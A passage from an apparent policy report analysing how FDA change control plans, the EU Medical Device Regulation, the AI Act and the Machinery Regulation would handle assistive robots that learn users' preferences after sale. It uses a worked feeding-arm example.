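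Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Draft for the feeding arm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | After each answer, the software may change the speed and clearance weights on that arm alone. The clearance weight must stay at 0.5 or above. The features and the update rule stay fixed. |
| Data management | The software learns from three of every four answers and reserves the fourth for testing. |
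| Re-training | Each answer used for learning causes one update, with a step size of 1. |
| Performance evaluation | The learned weights must predict at least 90% of the reserved answers. The spoon must strike the face in fewer than 1 meal in 1,000. |
| Update procedures | The arm tells the user what will change. A button restores the factory weights. |
| Impact assessment | The company weighs meals that suit the user better against a higher risk of contact with the face. |

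The re-training part is the easiest to write, because the manufacturer knows the update rule exactly. But the FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent "overtraining on repeated data", and a carer who presses the same button at every meal would produce such data. The software could ignore repeated answers to the same question, but it would then learn more slowly from a user who repeats an answer because they are sure.

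The plan must also say whether the changes are automatic. The FDA considers a change manual if it involves human input or review, and IMDRF explicitly includes input from patients. The diner provides input by comparing approaches A and B, but has not reviewed the effect on approach C. It would be more accurate to call the update a combination of manual and automatic, since the user supplies an answer and the software calculates and installs the result.

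### Where should the permitted range end?

In the worked example, the diner's first answer lowers the clearance weight to 0.69, which is inside the draft range. A second identical answer would lower it to 0.42, which is outside the range, so the software would have to reject that update.

The plan has to specify what happens when an answer would push a weight past its limit. The software could stop the clearance weight at 0.5 and still let the speed weight rise to 1.49. But approach C, the fastest and closest of the three, would then score 1.54 to approach A's 1.49, so the arm would choose a closer approach than the one the diner asked for, despite the limit. If the software discarded the answer entirely, the speed and clearance weights would stay at 1.26 and 0.69, and A would beat C by 1.34 to 1.33.

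A minimum for one weight works badly because the ratio between the weights decides which movement scores highest. A speed weight of 5 and a clearance weight of 0.5 would satisfy the draft plan, even though speed would count ten times as much as clearance. Among these three approaches, C scores higher than A once the speed weight is more than twice the clearance weight. A better rule would require the clearance weight to be at least half the speed weight. The weights after the diner's first answer barely meet this condition, and those after the second clearly fail it.

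The manufacturer could work out that rule because the example has only three movements. A real arm plans a new movement whenever the diner's head is in a different place, so the manufacturer would have to find a suitable limit by testing.

The FDA also expects a planned change to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Switching from B to A brings the spoon closer to the face, which does not improve safety, so the company would have to argue that an arm is more effective when it feeds people the way they like, perhaps with evidence that they eat more or need less help.

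It is not clear how specific a plan like this has to be. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), an FDA official's presentation on generative AI for mental health, describes this part of a plan as "what" the manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". The maker of a feeding arm can state the range of reward functions the arm might learn, but not which one it will learn, because that depends on the diner. In the same presentation, given in November 2025, three months after the FDA reissued its guidance, Guerrieri also asks how specific planned changes can be for generative AI and which guardrails should limit automatic updates.

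### The missing reference standard

The performance tests need a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the most suitable way to establish the true condition in each case. For Fibresolve, this was mostly surgical tissue. The FDA also wants the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites.

The test data must come from the same diner who supplied the training data, because data from another site would describe another person's preferences. The draft plan therefore reserves some of the diner's answers for testing, but a short fitting session provides very few. If the diner answers 20 questions, as many as in one of the exoskeleton studies, five are reserved. Even if the software predicts all five correctly, the company can say with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is above 55%, and guessing would achieve 50%. To show 90% accuracy with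 the same confidence, the company would need 29 reserved answers, all predicted correctly.

A more serious problem is that the user's answers may be biased, and collecting more of them would not fix this. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them. Here they would often coincide. For example, if a diner with a weak right hand tends to choose whichever option is on the left-hand switch, the training answers and the reserved answers contain the same bias. The software could then predict every reserved answer and still have learned the wrong objective.

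A company could reduce this problem by collecting the test data in another way. For example, the arm could learn from switch presses while a researcher asks the diner which meals went well. The weak hand would not affect the spoken answers. But if a carer both pressed the switches and spoke for the diner, the two sources would still agree because both came from the carer, even if the carer misjudged what the diner wanted.

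Preferences can also change, which makes old test answers unreliable. A feeding-arm company could define its reference standard as "the diner's current answers", so the method would stay the same when the answers changed. But if the diner became too ill to answer and a relative took over, the method would change. In the FDA's ventilator example, a different reference standard required a new application, so the company might have to apply again because of one customer's illness.

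Safety has a better reference standard than preference, because sensors can record the force of a spoon against the face and a clinician can judge whether a diner choked. The plan should test the two separately, since a robot arm can pass on safety while its preference score means very little.

### How many meals would a test take?

The draft plan allows the spoon to strike the face in fewer than 1 meal in 1,000. This limit is not especially strict, since someone who eats three meals a day with the arm could still be struck about once a year. The FDA asks how a manufacturer will choose its sample size but gives no figure, so the threshold and the 95% confidence level here are illustrative.

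If the true risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* meals without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is lower, the company needs enough meals to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A user who eats three meals a day would take about 2.7 years to reach 2,995 meals. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 meals, or 4.3 years.

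The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every meal, which requires the weights to stay the same. If the diner answers one question a week, each version of the objective lasts for 21 meals, and a week without a failure shows only that the risk is below about 13%. The company would also collect this evidence while the diner was already using the new weights, whereas the FDA expects a change to pass its tests before release.

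Combining data from many users would be quicker. A thousand users would produce 3,000 meals in a day, but the data would average over a thousand different objectives. Suppose 1 arm in 100 has learned weights that make it strike the user's face at 1 meal in 20, and the other arms never do. The average risk is 1 in 2,000 meals, well within the limit, but the users of the faulty arms are struck about once a week.

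### Testing the whole range before sale

The alternative is to test every permitted objective in advance. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The company would have to show that every permitted set of weights is acceptably safe for anyone the arm is meant for. It would not have to show that the learned weights are right for a particular diner, so it would not need the missing reference standard. The arm might still feed someone safely but in a way they dislike.

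The cost depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose the company builds 100 test rigs, each of which serves 30 meals a day to a dummy with force sensors in its face. Together they serve 3,000 meals a day, just enough to test one combination of weights. If the company tests five values for each weight, the time needed rises as follows:

| Number of features | Combinations of weights | Testing time |
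|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the feeding example | 25 | 25 days |
| 4, as in the study of Jaco handovers | 625 | 1.7 years |
| 6, as in Ramella's exoskeleton study | 15,625 | 43 years |
| 7, as in *QuickLAP* | 78,125 | 214 years |

The choice of movement depends only on the ratios between weights, so the company could fix one weight and divide all these figures by five, but seven features would still take 43 years.

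Testing movements would be more efficient than testing weights. In the three-approach example, the arm chooses B when the speed weight is less than 1.2 times the clearance weight, A when it is between 1.2 and 2 times, and C beyond that. If the plan keeps the speed weight below twice the clearance weight, only A and B are possible, so the company has two movements to test. Testing only the two ends of a range would be a mistake. If the speed weight could be anything from half to three times the clearance weight, the ends would produce B and C, and the company would never test A.

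In a real kitchen the number of movements grows again, because the arm responds to the position of the head, the plate and the chair. A simulator could search this larger set for the worst cases, much as He and Dragan's software searches for difficult driving scenes. The FDA also expects tests on the hardware, so simulation couldn't replace them entirely.

Testing before sale also has to allow for the company's own updates. IMDRF advises considering carefully how changes to every device interact with changes for one patient. Suppose the company releases software that measures clearance from the whole arm instead of the spoon tip. A clearance weight of 0.69 would then mean something different, so a diner's learned weights could produce a movement that neither the diner nor the company has seen. The company would have to repeat its range tests with the new software or reset every arm to its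 factory weights.

If the company has tested the whole range, it can reasonably argue that it needs no plan for updates within that range, because the FDA would have reviewed every permitted objective as part of the device. A plan would be more useful for widening the range later. For example, it could specify which tests the arm must pass before the company lowers the minimum clearance weight from 50% to 40% of the speed weight. That change would be much closer to the FDA's examples, because the company would make it itself, on all its arms, after testing.

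### Who defines the objective?

The FDA's guidance defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". According to MedDeviceGuide, the August 2025 version keeps this wording, which the FDA took from a 2023 executive order. The definition fits software that detects misplaced feeding tubes, because people decide what counts as misplaced before the software runs.

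It fits a learned objective less neatly. The diner is human and helps define the objective, but indirectly and gradually, and may not know what the weights are. Alternatively, the manufacturer could say that the human-defined objective is "choose the movements this user prefers". Under that description, the objective never changes, and learning new weights only makes the arm better at achieving it. This is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of the missing reference standard, because the manufacturer would have to show that the arm does choose the movements the user prefers.

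The definition probably makes little legal difference. If someone argued successfully that the arm was not AI, the guidance would not apply, but the law on change control plans still would. Carvalho and colleagues report that the FDA had authorised 53 devices with plans by the end of 2024, only 15 of which used AI or machine learning. The definition matters more as a sign of what the FDA had in mind. The FDA's protocol measures a device's performance against a goal that someone has already set, and gives no method for checking the goal.

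### When a new objective becomes a new intended use

A change control plan cannot go beyond the device's intended use, which for the feeding arm might be to help people with weak or paralysed arms to eat. A preference for speed over clearance changes how the arm does this, but not its purpose. If the diner taught the arm to deliver tablets with breakfast, the purpose would change because the arm would be giving medication, and dropping a tablet is a more serious failure than dropping food.

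A device's intended use can also change by accident, as with the FDA's intensive care alarm. In that example, a person noticed the software's new ability and the company wanted to make a claim about it. If a feeding robot's use changed as it learned at home, the company might never find out. It would then make no new claim, and the label would still describe a feeding arm.

The feature list limits how far this drift can go. An arm that scores movements only on speed and clearance cannot learn to give medication, whatever its weights. A method that lets users add features in ordinary language removes that protection. A plan could therefore let feedback change the weights but require the manufacturer to approve any new feature.

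Fixed features don't rule out drift completely. Suppose an exoskeleton scores patterns of assistance partly on how hard the wearer's muscles work. If the weight on effort is negative, the device reduces the wearer's effort and acts as a mobility aid. If feedback makes the weight positive, the same device makes walking harder and acts more like exercise equipment for rehabilitation. A manufacturer that sells it only as a mobility aid would have no evidence for the second purpose. The plan could prevent this by requiring the weight to stay negative.

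Drift can also involve the person using the device. If a relative with a swallowing disorder starts to use the arm, the weights might stay within their range while the risk of choking rises sharply. No limit on the weights would detect this, so the company would need some way to confirm who is eating.

### Which learned objectives could a plan cover?

No regulator has ruled on a learned reward function for an assistive robot, so the judgements below are interpretations of the FDA's guidance and examples. The FDA might disagree with any of them except the last, which follows from the law.

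| What changes | Could a plan cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few weights, within a range tested before sale | Probably, though it may not need one | The company can test the permitted movements in advance |
| The limits of that range, which the manufacturer widens for all users | Yes, if the tests are specific enough | The company can test the change before release |
| The timing of an exoskeleton's assistance, to reach a walking speed set by a therapist | Probably | Anyone can measure the speed |
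| The amount of help, learned from the wearer's comfort | Doubtful | Comfort may conflict with recovery, which takes weeks to measure |
| Many weights, with no tested range | Probably not | There are too many combinations, and each lasts for too few meals |
| Features that the user adds in ordinary language | Probably not | The manufacturer cannot list them in advance |
| A new purpose, such as giving medication | No | A plan must stay within the intended use |

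A company could improve its chances by restricting learning to fitting sessions. The arm would collect answers during a session but keep its old weights until the software had checked that the new ones were within the permitted range and used them to simulate some recent meals. A therapist could then watch the arm perform the movements that had changed, and accept or reject the changes. The diner would wait longer for each improvement, but the company could test it first, as manufacturers do in all six of the FDA's examples. Even this version might fail outside the United States, because IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow a plan to include changes for a single patient.

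## Does EU medical device law let a robot change after certification?

In the EU, notified bodies, which are mostly private companies, do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. They assess and certify almost all medical devices above Class I, and a manufacturer must go back to its notified body before making certain changes. As of October 2026, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan. The European Commission has proposed one, but the proposal is not yet law. The EU's AI Act has its own rule for systems that keep learning after sale, but that rule will not affect medical devices before August 2028, and the Commission's proposal could displace it.

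### What a certificate covers

A notified body can issue two certificates under Annex IX of the MDR, the usual assessment procedure. The first covers the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and monitoring devices. The second covers the technical documentation of one device, which describes the device's design, intended purpose and the evidence that it is safe. Only Class III devices and some implants need the second certificate. For an exoskeleton in Class IIa, the notified body approves the quality system and checks the documentation of a representative device.

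The duty to ask about changes is clearest for the second certificate. Under section 4.10 of Annex IX, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body then either adds a supplement to the certificate or requires a new assessment. For the first certificate, section 2.4 requires the manufacturer to report plans for "substantial changes" to its quality system or to the range of devices it covers, but the MDR does not define "substantial". Annex VII partly addresses this by requiring notified bodies to cover changes in their contracts with manufacturers. A company that wanted to add reward learning to a certified exoskeleton would almost certainly have to ask its notified body first, but the details would be in their private contract.

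The manufacturer of a Class I feeding arm has no notified body to consult about design changes. It must take those changes into account and keep the technical documentation up to date, but it alone decides whether the arm still meets the requirements.

The MDR has no specific rule for changes that a device makes to itself. Section 4.10 requires approval for changes to an approved device and does not specify who makes them, but its procedure begins when "the manufacturer plans" a change. A change that results from a diner choosing between two approaches is not one the manufacturer planned. A company could therefore present its update rule and its permitted range of weights as part of the design, and ask the notified body to assess them once. The FDA seems to have accepted a similar arrangement for the iLet's insulin doses.

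Section 17.1 of Annex I to the MDR makes it harder to let a robot change after certification, because it requires a device's software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Two robot arms with different learned weights will approach the same diner differently, and a single arm may approach that diner differently in June than it did in January. The company would have to argue that the repeatability requirement applies to the update rule, which always produces the same weights from the same answers.

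The most detailed official guidance on changes, MDCG 2020-3, is of limited help because it concerns devices with certificates from before the MDR. These devices may stay on sale until 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, provided their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission. Its flowcharts help a company decide whether a change is significant enough to lose this permission. They were not written to tell holders of MDR certificates which changes to report.

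One of its examples comes close to reward learning: replacing input that the user had to enter with a closed-loop algorithm counts as a significant change. By analogy, a company makes a significant change when it adds a learner that infers an arm's speed, which an installer used to type in. The analogy doesn't help decide whether each later update to the learner's weights is also significant.

### The proposal of December 2025

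The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023, 16 December 2025) would amend the MDR and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), an evaluation concluded that the current rules were causing unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

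Notified bodies would have to sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without telling them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan.

The EU system would differ from the American one mainly in who decides. The FDA applies its own guidance to every plan. In the EU, a manufacturer would agree each plan with one of the notified bodies, of which the European Commission counted 51 in December 2025, and would pay that body for the assessment. One body might accept a rule that the arm's clearance weight must be at least half its speed weight, while another might refuse it. The proposal gives manufacturers and notified bodies a legal basis for a structured dialogue before an application, which would be useful for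 a question this new. It would also require the national authority responsible for a notified body to decide disputes between that body and manufacturers.

The Commission's summary of the proposal leaves open whether a plan could cover changes that a device makes automatically, or differently for each patient. But the Commission wants the EU to make more use of the work of IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators, which discusses both kinds of change in its principles. A Class I arm would not benefit directly, because its manufacturer has no notified body to agree a plan with.

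Certificates currently last for at most five years, after which the notified body assesses whether to renew them. The Commission's proposal would remove this limit and replace renewal with periodic reviews in proportion to the device's risk, though a notified body could still set an end date if it had good reason. Renewal may be little more than paperwork for a conventional device, but for a model of exoskeleton whose units have been learning for five years, it provides a fixed date on which an outsider can ask what they have learned. A periodic review could serve the same purpose if the reviewer asked about this.

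Other checks would also become less frequent. For most Class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body would assess the documentation of one representative device from each group or category, or just one from the whole portfolio. If no safety issues arose, it could audit the manufacturer every two years. Manufacturers would update their periodic safety reports less often.

Two other parts of the proposal would probably suit a learning robot better. The first would let the Commission and member states set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test innovative devices under strict oversight. Regulators could, for example, track how the learned weights in 20 feeding arms changed over several months before deciding what a change control plan should contain. The second would promote evidence from computer simulation, which could make it more practical to test a full range of weights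 before sale. The same tests can take decades on physical rigs.

### Reactions and progress

Industry broadly welcomes the reform. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, supports many of the changes to the diagnostics rules and wants some strengthened, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. In *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the German industry association Pharma Deutschland praises improvements in a draft report by the European Parliament's public health committee. In *Proposal for a Regulation*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, supports the simplification but wants predictable certification and no divergence between notified bodies. Negotiating change control plans individually could make both harder to achieve.

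Some doctors also want such plans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, from a surgeons' society, supports them, though it covers surgical products rather than assistive robots.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, is more critical, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It also accused the public health committee of missing a chance to improve safety. Its members include notified bodies, which earn fees from these checks, but the warning may still be right.

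The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, reviewed the proposal in a progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November. Even if Parliament voted in favour, the proposal would not become law until Parliament and the Council had agreed on the same text.

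### Changes determined in advance

The AI Act applies to medical devices alongside the MDR. Under the Act, the robot's manufacturer is the "provider", the company responsible for the AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but left its rules on substantial modification, predetermined changes and feedback loops unchanged.

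The Act's definition of AI suits a learned objective better than the FDA's, which refers to "human-defined objectives". The Act's definition covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" that may adapt after deployment. But the Act's rules on change apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

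Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

The AI Act's exemption for learning comes closer to what a reward learner needs than any of the FDA's six examples. In recital 128 of the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers describe the exempt learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A feeding arm that learns to approach faster fits that description, but an arm that learns to hand out tablets has acquired a new function.

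Whether the exemption applies depends largely on what "pre-determined" means. As with an American plan, the company can determine the permitted range of weights but not the weights that a particular diner's arm will reach. On a strict reading, a change is pre-determined only if the company can state the result in advance. But a company that knew the result could simply install it, so on this reading the exemption would cover almost nothing.

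Accepting a documented and tested range is more sensible. In the feeding example, keeping the speed weight below twice the clearance weight leaves only approaches A and B, and the company could document both. It could not document such a range for a learner that lets users add features in ordinary language.

The exemption also does not affect the MDR, so a learned change that is exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act could still need a notified body's approval as a change to the medical device.

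It is unclear who is responsible if the robot learns something the manufacturer did not foresee. Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Suppose the staff of a care home correct an exoskeleton for months until it works against the wearer's muscles instead of helping them. The home might then have taken over the manufacturer's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer would have to give the home technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, but the home's nurses would have little use for these. The home could argue that it had only used a learning robot normally, and that the manufacturer should have planned for this.

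### The duty on feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop and requires appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

A robot that learns from reactions to its own behaviour has such a loop by design. Suppose the diner in the feeding example prefers approach B, the slower one that keeps its distance, but presses the wrong switch when answering the first question. The weights move to (1.26, 0.69), and the scores become 1.34 for A, 1.33 for C and 1.12 for B. If the arm next asks about B again, one correct answer restores B to the highest score.

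But suppose the software asks only about the two approaches it currently scores highest. The next question is then A or C, and the diner chooses A because C is worse. The same thing happens at the following question, and only then does B rise to second place, where the diner can choose it. Undoing the mistake takes three answers instead of one, because the mistake also changed which questions the arm asked.

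Pathak and Krishna found a similar effect in simulations. A manufacturer could weaken the loop by sometimes asking about movements the arm no longer favours, though users might enjoy that less than the steadily improving options in Dennler and colleagues' study.

Article 15 may not cover the whole problem. A wrong ranking that perpetuates itself fits the words "biased outputs" reasonably well. A robot that gradually makes its user want more help is harder to fit, because its outputs may match the user's current wishes perfectly.

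### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Parliament had earlier wanted to move every product law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Lawmakers ultimately did this only for machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

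Medical devices therefore stay in Section A, and the duties for high-risk AI in these products start on 2 August 2028. Some of the duties may be lighter by then, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit for products whose own law already gives at least equal protection.

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and that product requires a conformity assessment by a third party, such as a notified body. A Class I feeding arm doesn't require one, so its AI is not high-risk under this article, however dangerous its learner might be. A Class IIa exoskeleton does require one, as would a feeding arm that a stricter MDR rule moved into a higher class. The Omnibus adds that a third-party assessment required solely for matters such as radio interference does not count, so fitting Wi-Fi would not by itself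 make the arm's software high-risk.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. As in the original Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. The new text adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to recital 7 of the Omnibus, the provider determines this purpose.

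A new Article 6(1a) lists uses that do not make AI a safety component. Parliament's summary describes them as functions that only assist users or optimise performance. The wording in the Official Journal of the European Union, reflected in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), is narrower. It covers only AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. AI that assists users can therefore still count as a safety component if the assistance is related to safety.

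Recital 7 is more favourable to manufacturers. There, "non-safety related aspects" qualifies only quality control, and user assistance is listed without that limit. A court would normally follow the article, since a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot override it. Article 6(1b) limits the exclusion further. AI whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if its purpose is convenience.

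### Is the preference learner a safety component?

The answer would matter if the feeding arm were in Class IIa. Its manufacturer would then say that the learner exists for comfort, because it ranks ways of delivering food, a separate system stops the arm on contact, and the diner could still eat with the factory weights if the learner broke. This description would count for a lot, since the provider determines the intended purpose.

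But one of the learner's two weights controls how far the spoon stays from the face. If the company's risk analysis lists that distance as protection against injury, the company can hardly claim that the learner has nothing to do with safety. It could let the learner set a preferred distance while other software enforces a fixed minimum. That would strengthen its case under the first half of the definition, but the company would still have to show that a failure of the learner would not endanger anyone.

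An engineer and a regulator could disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, a diner with a weak hand might keep pressing the switch that is easier to press, and the arm might learn to move fast and close to the diner. An engineer could say that nothing malfunctioned, because the software followed its update rule perfectly. A regulator could answer that the software failed, because its job was to learn what the diner wanted. The engineer's reading would exclude most of the ways a learned objective goes wrong, which seems an odd result for a safety law.

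The definition also does not specify whether to count the arm's other safeguards. Bad weights could cause the spoon to injure someone, but with a working contact stop, the worst result might be sauce on the diner's cheek. Counting the safeguards rewards good design, but the classification then relies on safeguards that an assessor might want to examine first. Even a working contact stop would not help a diner who chokes because the food arrives too fast.

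These judgements about four possible learners are interpretations, since the new definition only took effect in July 2026:

| What the software learns | Could its failure endanger someone? | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Which dip to offer first | Hardly, unless the diner has an allergy | Probably not |
| Speed and clearance, within a range the company has tested | Only if the tests missed something | Arguable |
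| Speed and clearance, with no tested range | Yes, the spoon could hit the face at speed | Probably |
| How much help an exoskeleton gives | Yes, the wearer could fall | Probably |

The exoskeleton is the most practical case because it is the most likely to need a notified body already. A manufacturer whose learner falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category would avoid the Act's duty on feedback loops and its rule on substantial modification, but would still have to follow the MDR's rules on changes.

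A Class I arm could still count as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including emotion recognition. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. An arm that learned from the diner's facial expressions might qualify, although a recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The manufacturer could avoid the issue by having the arm learn from button presses instead.

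### Robots sold before August 2028

A high-risk system on the market by 2 August 2028 is exempt from the Act's duties unless its design changes significantly later. Cuatrecasas explains that lawfully selling a single unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model, provided the design stays the same. An exoskeleton maker could therefore sell one unit of a learning model in July 2028 and keep selling that model under the exemption for years.

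It is uncertain whether the learning itself would end this protection. In recital 177 of the original Act, lawmakers equate a significant change with a substantial modification, which suggests that predetermined learning should not count. But the exemption applies only if the provider determined the changes at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the documentation that the AI Act prescribes. An exoskeleton assessed only under the MDR may have no such record, though a careful manufacturer would write one anyway.

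Reform of the MDR could make the issue irrelevant. The European Commission proposes to move medical devices to Section B as well, so most of the AI Act would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then write AI requirements for medical devices, taking into account Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which includes the duty on feedback loops. It would not have to carry over the exemption for predetermined learning, which is in Section 5 of that chapter. If it did not, the maker of a learning exoskeleton would depend on the change control plan its notified body would agree to.

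## What does the EU Machinery Regulation require of a robot that learns?

The kitchen helper, the arm sold to the general public with no medical purpose, comes under machinery law unless it counts as a household appliance. From 20 January 2027, that law will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Unlike the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), it has rules written for machines that learn. Its preamble cites a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in existing product safety law for AI and robotics. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as central features of the new law.

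Some of these rules probably apply to medical robots too, because such robots must meet machinery requirements that are more specific than the MDR's, and the MDR has no specific rule for devices that change themselves. The maker of a Class I feeding arm should therefore expect to follow the machinery rules on learning, but would check its own compliance.

### What the robot may learn

Under the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation, a manufacturer must first assess the risks. For a machine that learns, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of its behaviour. The kitchen helper's manufacturer would have to consider the movements that any permitted reward weights could produce, not just those the arm makes with its factory weights. After the assessment, a manufacturer must design hazards out where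 it can, add protective measures where it can't, and warn users about any remaining risk. A warning in the manual that the arm may learn to move fast would not be enough if the manufacturer could have limited the speed.

The strongest restriction on learning is in section 1.2.1, on control systems. "No modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" generated by the machine or its operators, including during a learning phase, if the modifications could lead to hazardous situations. This ban seems to cover even learning meant to improve the user's comfort, because the section later repeats it without mentioning safety functions. A company might still argue that the ban protects only the limits of safety functions, since it first appears in a clause about those limits.

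The ban is more workable if it is read as requiring learning to stay within the range judged acceptable in the risk assessment. In the feeding example, this could mean keeping the speed weight below twice the clearance weight, which rules out the fastest and closest approach. Read literally, the ban could rule out most learning near people, since almost any increase in an arm's speed could contribute to a hazardous situation. But Annex III also allows for risks that manufacturers can only minimise, and for cases where the state of the art prevents them from fully meeting a requirement.

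A self-evolving control system must also not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This limits how far a learned objective can drift. Suppose the company defined the kitchen helper's task as moving objects between worktops, and a family later taught it to feed soup to someone who had had a stroke. The control system should then prevent the arm from putting a spoon in anyone's mouth. If the company had defined the task as "helping in the kitchen", the rule would hardly restrict the arm. However, a broad definition enlarges the risk assessment, because the company would then have to consider choking.

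It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it inherently safe. A button that restores the factory weights would be one way to do this.

### Comfort and explanations

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, comes closest to regulating the robot's objective. The manufacturer must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, and avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

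The European Union defines an operator to include anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, so a person who chooses between the arm's movements while eating probably qualifies. An arm that had learned a hurried carer's pace could breach these requirements without injuring anyone. An assessor would still need to find out what pace the person wanted, and Annex III provides no test for that.

### What the robot must record

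The robot must record data on how its safety software makes decisions and keep it for a year. It must also keep a log of new versions of that software for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show a national authority, if it gives a reason for asking, that the robot conforms to the regulation. These provisions give an injured user no right to see the records.

Neither record has to include the reward weights if the preference learner is not part of the safety software. After an accident, an investigator could find out why the contact stop failed to trigger, but perhaps not why the arm was approaching so fast.

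A separate requirement in section 1.1.9 may help. The machine must collect evidence of any modification to its software or "its configuration". If learned weights count as configuration, the machine would have to record evidence of every update. The section does not specify how long the evidence must be kept, so a company could perhaps delete it before anyone noticed a gradual change.

### When a notified body must assess the robot

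The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of machinery whose manufacturers must involve a third party. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and systems built into a machine that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour.

A contact stop that learned how much force its user could tolerate would fall into one of these two categories. If the company built the stop into the kitchen helper, a notified body would have to examine the stop but not the rest of the robot. If the company bought a learning component that a notified body had already assessed, that component would not need a second assessment.

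The company could not avoid the notified body by following a harmonised standard, as it could for some other safety products, such as conventional sensors that detect people. In recital 54, the European Union justifies the stricter treatment on the grounds that safety systems that learn depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which could make harm more likely and more severe.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

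The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that changes its weights in the user's home surely has it, but people disagree about whether the term also covers models that are trained in advance and frozen before sale, as most neural networks are.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that frozen models are covered too, because lawmakers were concerned about hard-to-predict behaviour that comes from training, whenever the training took place. A frozen network that detects anomalies in a factory would therefore need a notified body if it ensured a safety function. Intertek sells AI testing and would benefit from this interpretation, but recital 54 gives the interpretation some support, since a frozen network can be just as opaque and data-dependent as one that is still learning.

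The wording of the two categories favours a narrower reading. Both categories require machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, and the second condition would add nothing if every trained model were self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats the two as separate properties. Annex III links self-evolution to hazards that arise during the machine's lifecycle, which makes more sense if the behaviour can change after sale.

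Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies.

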